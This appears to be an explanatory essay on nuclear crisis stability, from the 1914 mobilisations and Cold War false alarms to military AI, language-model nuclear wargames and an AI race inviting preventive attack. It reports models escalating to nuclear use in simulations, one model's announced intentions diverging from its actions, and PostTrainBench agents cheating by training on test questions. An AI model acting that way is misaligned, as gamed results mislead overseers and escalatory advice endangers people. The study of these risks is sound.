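*New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), debates how far such military pressures explain the war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a search for a settlement, but he argues that the search began only because earlier military moves had made war seem likely. German leaders had assumed that Russia was bluffing. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, changed course when he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna negotiate. The same Russian measures also strengthened his generals' case for war.

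Trachtenberg also doubts that leaders stumbled into war without knowing the danger. Russian ministers tried to keep their preparations secret because they knew Germany might respond. On 30 July France advised Russia to continue its preparations while claiming to slow them down. Even after war broke out, French President Raymond Poincaré feared Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because he expected to win and thought an early peace would leave Germany as strong as ever.

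The governments also accepted military delays for political reasons. German leaders waited for Russia to mobilise first so that their public would see the war as defensive, although the generals wanted to move sooner. France kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German border to avoid appearing provocative. Politicians could evidently still override the military timetable for a day or two, at least when they had a strong reason.

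Dale Copeland, a political scientist who replied to Trachtenberg in the forum, puts the responsibility mainly on Germany. He argues that it preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. France and Russia mobilised because they believed, correctly in his view, that Germany was bent on war. If so, it matters little who mobilised first. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), Keir Lieber also argues that Germany chose war deliberately, and that its planners expected a long and difficult one. Van Evera's view has support in a Bavarian diplomat's report that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Van Evera cites the Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but this is weaker evidence, because leaders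 say such things to soldiers whatever they believe.

The military plans can explain why a quarrel over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium, and why the last diplomatic efforts had hours rather than weeks to succeed, but not why Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia or why Germany promised to support it. Deliberate choice explains those decisions well, along with both sides' efforts to make the enemy look like the aggressor. It explains Bethmann's reversal less well, unless he sent the telegram to Vienna mainly to shift the blame, as some historians believe.

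The disagreement is therefore largely about what Germany would have done with another week. If Bethmann sincerely wanted a settlement on 30 July, a plan that let the German army mobilise and wait might have given him time to get one. If Copeland is right, the extra week would probably have made no difference. Trachtenberg points out that no government had given much thought to the terms of a settlement, so even a willing chancellor would have needed the time. Schelling's generation concluded from 1914 that generals needed tight control, but Gavin and Trachtenberg both doubt that lesson.

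### Firing on a warning

By the 1980s, the delays that mattered had shrunk from days to minutes. A missile fired from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about thirty minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in under twelve. Under a policy of launch on warning, a government fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. If officials need eight minutes to detect and assess an attack and another eight to send and carry out the order, a thirty-minute flight leaves a leader fourteen minutes to decide, and a twelve-minute flight leaves none.

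The case for launch on warning is that it could prevent a disarming strike. In the earlier example of 100 ten-warhead missiles on each side, a first strike leaves the victim with 40 warheads. If the victim fires in time, the attacker hits empty silos and faces 1,000 warheads in return. The threat can deter even an attacker that doubts it. An attacker that sees a 30 percent chance of the victim firing in time must expect an average of 328 warheads in return instead of 40.

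The case against is that a launch on a false alarm would start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. Let C be what a government loses by firing on a false alarm, and B what it gains by firing before a real attack lands instead of afterwards with whatever survives. Firing is the better choice only if the chance that the attack is real is greater than

C/(B + C).

If C is 100 and B is 50, the government should be at least 67 percent sure that an attack is real before it fires. If it also has submarines that can retaliate later, it gains much less from firing its silo missiles in time. If that lowers B to 5, it should be at least 95 percent sure. In both cases, it should not fire on the alarm in the crisis example, which has only a 50 percent chance of being real.

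A policy that deters attacks can still make war more likely overall. Suppose it cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from 10 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. The benefit disappears if the chance of launching on a false alarm rises above 9 in 10,000 a year. With three serious false alarms a year, officials would have to keep the chance of a mistaken launch below 3 in 10,000 per alarm. Nobody knows how likely such mistakes are, or how much the policy reduces the risk of attack.

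Hermann adds that a launch on warning would probably be large, because leaders would see little point in leaving missiles in silos that were about to be hit. Closely linking the warning system to the weapons also leaves fewer chances to catch an error, and in a crisis people may skip time-consuming checks. A rival that knows about the policy must also fear a mistaken launch.

Missile defences can leave even less time for judgment. A space-based system that shoots down missiles while their engines are burning has only three to five minutes to detect a launch, fire and check the result. Hermann thought people could play at most a superficial part in decisions that fast. He was writing about Reagan's missile defence programme, but the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome would face the same limit. Mistakenly firing an interceptor would do less harm than mistakenly firing a nuclear missile,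 unless it also set off offensive weapons.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and concluded after about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of missiles twice in one week.

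In 1979 no confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union made an attack seem likely, and the separate sensors clearly showed that none was under way. Conditions were worse on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down the Korean airliner and about six weeks before Able Archer. Sunlight reflected from high clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal falsely that the United States had launched one missile and then four more.

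The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had thought the odds were about even. The satellite system was new, the radars had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. If a fault is 90 times as likely as a real attack to produce a report of five missiles, such a report lowers an even chance of attack to about 1 percent.

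It is unclear how close this alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and the officers above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. Still, both alarms ended safely because people checked one source of information against another, and a shorter missile flight would not have left the minutes needed to do that.

In the late 1980s, analysts discussed ways to gain minutes of warning. One proposal was for each side to keep its missile submarines a minimum distance from the other's coast, so that their missiles would take longer to arrive. The INF Treaty had a similar effect because it removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning.

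### Who may give the order

A government can protect its missiles and still be unable to retaliate if an attack kills the people who can order their use. The American analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Hermann, estimated that Soviet submarines on routine patrol could have hit half of the 400 most important sites in the American nuclear command system.

One remedy is to delegate launch authority in advance. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Delegation makes killing the president less useful to an attacker and gives a government less reason to fire before its leaders die. But it also means that more people could wrongly use nuclear weapons. If each of ten commanders had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so during a crisis, the chance that at least one would is about 1 percent.

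Hermann expected American presidents to delegate launch authority in a grave crisis. He noted that many weapons had physical locks, but submarine missiles did not, so a crew could launch them by itself. A rival that believed its opponent had widely delegated authority would have good reason to be more frightened, since persuading one leader to hold back would no longer prevent a launch.

The Soviet Union approached the problem differently with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call "Dead Hand". By the usual account, which relies heavily on interviews with former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and check whether it could still communicate with the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general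 staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter's advantage was that a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he were killed. The system checked whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, which is easier to determine than whether an attack is coming. Soviet satellites falsely reported an incoming attack in 1983. The final decision also remained with the officers in the bunker.

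The system was much less useful as a deterrent because the Soviet government kept it secret. American planners who did not know about it might still have believed that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation. The officers in the bunker would also have had to decide alone, with no way to learn whether the explosions came from an all-out attack, a limited one or an accident. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

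### Four days in May 2025

Conventional weapons can create similar time pressure when both sides have nuclear arms. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants used, and the two air forces fought at long range across the border. Both sides then launched drone and missile attacks.

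Early on 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, later said his forces were due to attack at 4:30 that morning but that the Indian missiles had arrived first. Pakistan launched its own strikes within hours. Officials announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then denied that one had taken place. By evening the two governments had agreed to a ceasefire.

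India's missiles included the BrahMos, which can cover 100 kilometres in about 100 seconds. An adviser to Sharif said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a political reason to stress the danger, and radar could not have identified the warhead, however long Pakistan had. The safe course was to wait for the missile to land. Pakistan had also held back in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos into its territory.

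India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, exchanged fast conventional strikes for four days and then stopped, but this does not show that such exchanges are safe. If each clash had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, 19 out of 20 would still end without it. The outcome also depended on choices that future governments may not repeat. India at first avoided Pakistani military targets, for example, and an Indian defence attaché later said this restriction had caused the loss of some aircraft.

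An air force that has learned this lesson will want to destroy the other side's air defences first. Pakistan would find it hard to tell such an attack from the start of a much larger war, and its aircraft and missiles would be safer if they struck first. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets. The command would allow it to hit back faster, but would ease the pressure to fire early only if the rockets could survive an Indian attack.

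## How AI in military forces changes a crisis

When India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other in May 2025, each side had only seconds to identify what was coming. Militaries are now adding AI to the sensors, weapons and headquarters they would rely on in such a crisis. As with a new missile or radar, what matters is how much AI adds to the advantage of striking first and how much time it leaves to check information before acting. If leaders also ask AI for advice, any tendencies in that advice matter too.

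### Finding what was hidden

AI could expose hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers by analysing data that militaries already collect. Satellites, underwater microphones and radio receivers produce far more than analysts can examine. Software that combined it all might pick out the faint traces of a submarine, or follow every launcher from its garrison. AI might also guide interceptors well enough to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. A state with both abilities could strike first and expect little retaliation.

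Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and 450 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart needs 1,000 warheads to aim two at each. If AI correctly classifies 90 percent of the launchers and 90 percent of the decoys, 180 warheads are enough, but five launchers escape. At 99 percent, the attacker needs only about 108 warheads, but it still has a 40 percent chance of overlooking at least one launcher, which could then be used to retaliate.

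In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that any AI could make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed rival. To escape retaliation, the attacker would need either a strike that destroys nearly every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores of spare weapons at about the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned.

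Nobody could test such an attack realistically, because the opponent would not take part in a rehearsal. Suppose the attack has 1,000 essential steps. If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. A planner would need thousands of realistic trials to tell these two cases apart. Backup systems would improve the odds, but not against a fault they share with the main systems.

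The defender can also make the problem harder by building more decoys and by choosing at random, since no computer can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. If the oceans became transparent, submarines could carry their missiles in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels could not hunt them. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining so many sensor readings may be too hard for any computer.

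Missile defence has similar limits. Large numbers of decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm it, and other weapons could bypass it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. As evidence that smuggling works, Fearon mentions the Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian airfields in 2025 from deep inside Russia. But those drones hit long-range bombers on the ground, so the attack also shows that cheap weapons can threaten nuclear forces kept in the open.

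All this makes a planned attack on a well-protected nuclear power look very unwise. It offers less reassurance about the years in which states are still adapting, because software can improve within months while a new submarine takes many years to build. Some of the remedies are alarming too. One is to smuggle bombs into a rival's harbours, but a government that found one would not know how many others there were. Another is to program missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, which would protect them from hackers but stop their owner from correcting a mistake. Fearon acknowledges that the effort to restore a secure force could itself be dangerous.

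Fear of such a capability can matter even if the capability wouldn't work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. In the strike-or-wait game, a government that thinks its rival has located its launchers expects a larger loss, S, from being struck first. If F is 80 and S rises from 100 to 200, striking becomes the better choice once the chance of attack passes 57 percent, instead of 89 percent. The government may also think the rival is more likely to strike. The rival can't easily correct the mistake, because showing what its sensors miss would tell the other side where to hide.

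Fearon also thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis or the first days of a war. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which helps only if the state that owns them believes they are.

He guesses that AI will favour the defence in conventional war, because better targeting hurts troops who have to cross open ground. Cyberattacks might encourage caution, since a commander who suspects his systems are compromised has less confidence in any complicated operation, but only if both sides have the same doubts. A state that could clean its own networks while disabling its rival's would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

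### When machines are faster than leaders

AI can give leaders more time to decide as well as less. In the earlier example of a thirty-minute missile flight, a leader had fourteen minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment of the attack from eight minutes to two, the leader would have twenty. If the missile arrived in twelve minutes, the same saving would give the leader two minutes instead of none.

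This gain lasts only if the government uses it for checking. The government might instead plan to launch sooner, and a rival that expects this will hurry too. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI to shorten the time for human judgment. He writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems as well as their conventional forces. Commanders under pressure may get a list of options from an algorithm and never consider an unusual solution it leaves out. They may also trust the machine over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias.

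Suppose a system makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. An officer with an hour to review each recommendation might catch nine of the mistakes. An officer who has two minutes, and has seen the system be right hundreds of times, might catch two. A person reviews every recommendation in both cases, but eight mistakes get through instead of one. Kimball heads an organisation that campaigns for arms control, and his editorial doesn't measure how strongly time pressure and trust in the system affect review. But neither effect depends on exotic technology, and both would weaken the kind of human checking that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

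A machine that acts by itself removes human review. The US Defense Department calls a person "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person selects and authorises it. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its choices. If a defensive system fires within three seconds, its supervisor is on the loop but can rarely do anything useful. Kimball warns that autonomous conventional weapons might hit something connected to the other side's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation, even though nobody decided to take that risk.

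A government may see an advantage in giving up control to automated systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible, because leaders have less chance to back down. But automation would also make a rival's mistakes more dangerous, since no leader could stop the response to a false alarm or an accidental strike.

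### What nuclear states have pledged

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements.

| State | Statement | What people are supposed to control |
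|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and joint paper, 2022 | Its nuclear weapons at all times, and actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on their use |
| France | Joint paper of 2022, recalled in 2026 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
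| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report of 2026 | Nuclear matters generally, where human judgment is to be decisive |
| India | Statement of February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle it urges all nuclear states to endorse |

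The word "informing" in the American, British and French pledges could make a large difference. Read literally, it extends the pledges to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader. A pledge that covered only the decision would allow a president to choose between options that a machine had written, in response to an attack that only a machine had detected.

No state has explained in detail what its promise of human control rules out. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. Pakistan has stated its support for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia does not want in international agreements because international law does not define it. The pledges are also hard to check, because a foreign inspector who learned enough about a command system to confirm that people controlled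 it might also learn how to disable it.

UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, an informal exchange, in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Kimball wants a binding commitment to human control, regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and automatic barriers to stop AI systems from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would probably help most, because people overseeing AI systems need time to do more than approve what the systems propose.

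### Language models as advisers

A leader in a crisis might also ask for advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tested how these models behave in wargames, simulated conflicts in which players act as governments or commanders.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of such games among invented nations, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those games, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

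Few of these studies compare AI models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, American ships faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and players had no nuclear options. Each model simulated 80 games in each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

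In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets automatically. The second round showed no clear pattern. The models' choices were therefore not simply more aggressive than the experts'. The models were still poor substitutes for people, because describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. A staff could learn very little from such a model about how a particular rival cabinet would argue.

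Payne's simulation used newer models and included nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash faced each other, and sometimes themselves, as leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of all-out nuclear attack.

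| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation replaced the lesser escalation it had chosen with a more extreme one. The simulation sometimes did this to nuclear-level actions to represent accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

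Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. Even so, a tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought the model much safer than it was in games with them.

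The instructions explain some of the violence. In one scenario, players were told that the enemy might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant certain destruction. A player in the strike-or-wait game who believed this should also strike. The scoring rules also meant that threats of all-out attack had little effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon.

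No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one, whereas Powell's case for stability depends on a losing side being willing to back down. But in several scenarios the models were warned that backing down would bring disaster, and every game ended with a winner. Payne's players were all models, so the tournament can't show how often people would have conceded under the same rules.

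Jensen and colleagues, at the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, used simpler questions and many more of them. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying which real country had to decide, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. No model chose to use them in more than 2 percent of answers.

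These rates are lower than Payne's partly because they count answers instead of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's instructions and the way his players reacted to each other over many turns. A real crisis is also a series of decisions, so a low rate per answer can still mean a high risk over the whole crisis.

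Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once will probably not see that advice, but if five officials ask separately, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference need not be a bias, because the two countries have different forces and doctrines.

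There are no human answers to these questions yet, so nobody can say whether 8 or 23 percent is high. Human players would be an imperfect standard, because experts in a wargame know that nobody will die. A simulation can show that a particular model changes its advice under a deadline or when someone asks again, and those are good reasons not to rely on one answer. But a simulation can't measure the probability that a government would follow such advice in a real crisis, and a working system with other instructions and secret data might behave differently. Results from one company's model also can't be assumed to hold for another's, since GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently in the same tournament.

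### Whether AI could make a crisis safer

AI might also help prevent an accidental war. According to War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that using AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps expects the danger to be greatest before AGI arrives, when states can't judge each other's progress. AGI itself could then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

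The most direct benefit of AI is better warning. In the earlier example, an alarm in a severe crisis had about an even chance of being true. If AI made false alarms a tenth as common, such an alarm would be true 91 percent of the time. On an ordinary day, when an attack is very unlikely, about 99 alarms in 100 would still be false.

A more reliable alarm could also make launch on warning more tempting. The old alarm fell short of the 67 percent certainty that a government without a secure submarine force needed before firing. In a severe crisis, an alarm from the improved system would mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack. That would meet the standard, but 9 percent of the resulting launches would be mistakes. Nobody could confirm the 91 percent figure, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test the system on. Developers would have to rely on simulated data, which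 caused the false alarm of 1979, to estimate how well the system works.

Payne's games provide some evidence on whether language models can read a rival's intentions. Each model predicted its opponent's next action every turn. Claude's forecasts were close 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. A forecast counted as close if it was within 50 points of the actual action on a scale from −95 to 1,000. This standard is generous, since sanctions and a ground attack were only 50 points apart.

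The forecasts failed badly in some of the games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly acted less aggressively than it said it would, and its opponents learned to expect this. In one game Gemini noted that the empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another empty threat and lost to a nuclear attack. Accidents caused a different problem, because only the side that had one knew it was unintended, and its opponent could not have found this out from a better reading of past behaviour.

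AI is more likely to reduce misperception in slower work, such as searching years of sensor records for faults or comparing a rival's exercises with earlier ones. People doing this work have days to find the AI's mistakes, and a wrong answer does not trigger a weapons launch.

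## Whether a race for advanced AI invites attack

A country's effort to build more advanced AI could alarm its rivals even if its armed forces never used the result. The buildup here consists of data centres, advanced chips and the people who train AI models. Some strategists think the first country to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could disarm or dominate the rest. Its rivals would then be like a declining state facing a sudden loss of power. They could attack while they still had the means, or accept whatever terms the winner offered later.

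The argument that an AI race invites attack has five premises:

1. A lead in AI could give its holder a decisive advantage.
2. The advantage would come quickly and last.
3. Rivals would see it coming.
4. An attack could stop it at a bearable cost.
5. Leaders would believe all this.

Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. But an attack could happen even if some premises are false, because leaders might attack if they wrongly believed that AI would make a rival dominant.

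### Could a lead be decisive?

A superintelligence might find submarines, stop missiles, break into command networks and invent weapons that nobody has planned for, all at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that had the only such system to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

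According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), superintelligence would put a country's rivals at its mercy only if the gain in military power were sudden, because rivals could match a gradual gain or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that rivals could no longer destroy the country's cities. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence will do both, but don't claim that either is true. They take the assumption from people who want the United States to win the race, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If these advocates are right about what superintelligence could do, China and Russia have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival.

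Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI, which would match people across most intellectual work, is unlikely to bring easy victories. War is highly competitive, so an opponent will adapt to whatever a perfect intelligence recommends. AGI would also face the obstacles that already make wars between great powers so hard to win. The paper concludes that preemptive and preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers understand this. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike on a nuclear power support the same conclusion.

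These objections are strong when applied to an AI that gives generals better advice, since advice doesn't remove physical obstacles such as rivers. They are weaker when applied to inventions that nobody can yet describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government decide how likely the danger is. Nobody has described a workable way to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, though nobody can rule out the possibility.

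### Would the lead come quickly and last?

A small lead matters much more if research speeds up. If one country is six months ahead and progress continues at today's pace, its rival will reach the leader's present level in six months. By then the leader will have made another six months' worth of progress. But if research in the leading country ran ten times as fast, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in that time.

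AI that does AI research could cause such a jump, since each improvement would help to produce the next. The total gain depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. If each is half as large, the total approaches twice the first improvement, and if each is nine tenths as large, it approaches ten times the first. The process sustains itself only if each improvement leads to one at least as large, and even then it may eventually run short of chips, electricity or ideas.

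People can slow the process too. If AI did 80 percent of the research instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their usual speed, research would go five times as fast. Making the AI better at its share would not speed up research further.

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop have arguably begun, because programs that write code on their own have become crucial to AI engineering. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Ben Rank and colleagues tested AI agents on one part of this work, giving them ten hours and one powerful chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agent's models averaged 23 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions companies had released. On a test of using software tools, however, one agent's model scored 89 percent and the company's version scored 67.

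The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because companies spend far more time and computing power on this step. Newer agents have also appeared since. But people chose the task, supplied the raw models and had to check the results, because some agents cheated by training on the test questions. The experiment is evidence that AI can speed up parts of AI research, but it does not show a self-sustaining loop. In early 2026, the agents were still well short of replacing the people who do this work.

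In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientists will have to validate its discoveries, and factories will have to make the products. If he is right about the pace, AI rivals should be able to adjust to each other without fighting, as states do in the bargaining model of preventive war when power shifts gradually.

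A rival could also end a country's lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training, which would cost far less than producing them. Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leading country, because its lead will not last if spies can steal its work, but the rival may use force if they can't. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it easier to attack.

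### Would rivals see it coming?

A superintelligence project would be difficult to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to notice its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' activities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI closely and argues that American companies' security is unlikely to be good enough to prevent this.

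Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race without much risk of war under some conditions. Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the country would have no need to hurry. The country might mislead its rivals about its progress, though Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely. Or the rivals might expect to win and so see no point in risking a war, but this would require a dangerously close race, in which nobody had time to spare for safety.

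A rival can see a data centre without knowing how close its owner is to superintelligence. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that current assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. IAPS adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could therefore track an American project accurately and still miss its importance.

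This kind of uncertainty doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely. Debs and Monteiro showed that a government may attack without proof if it fears that a rival is secretly arming. A government that expected a sudden jump in a rival's AI capabilities would have to act on guesses about what was happening inside a building.

### Could an attack stop it at a bearable cost?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework for judging how strong the pressure to attack would be. It has four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, what the downsides of each would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

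A rough calculation shows how these variables interact. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would lead to its dominance, L what a government would lose if that happened, e the chance that an attack would prevent it, and w the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

p × e × L > w.

If L is 100, an open attack that costs 60 and has an even chance of success is never worthwhile, even if p is 100 percent. Covert sabotage that costs 5 and works 30 percent of the time is worthwhile if p exceeds 17 percent. But if sabotage also carries a 10 percent chance of starting a war that costs 200, its expected cost rises from 5 to 25, and it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 83 percent.

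Open war looks unlikely because the leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They call such an attack preemptive, though the usual term would be preventive.

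An attack would probably not achieve much. Even one that destroyed 90 percent of a country's computing power might only delay the project. A training run that would have taken three months on all the chips would take thirty months on the remaining tenth. That delay could let a rival catch up if it was one year behind, but not if it was five years behind. The designs and trained models would also survive if anyone had kept copies elsewhere. Israeli and American strikes on known buildings in Iran left a great deal of doubt about what remained.

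War could also start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. The dispute long predates the race, so a war over Taiwan would not show that AI alone had caused it.

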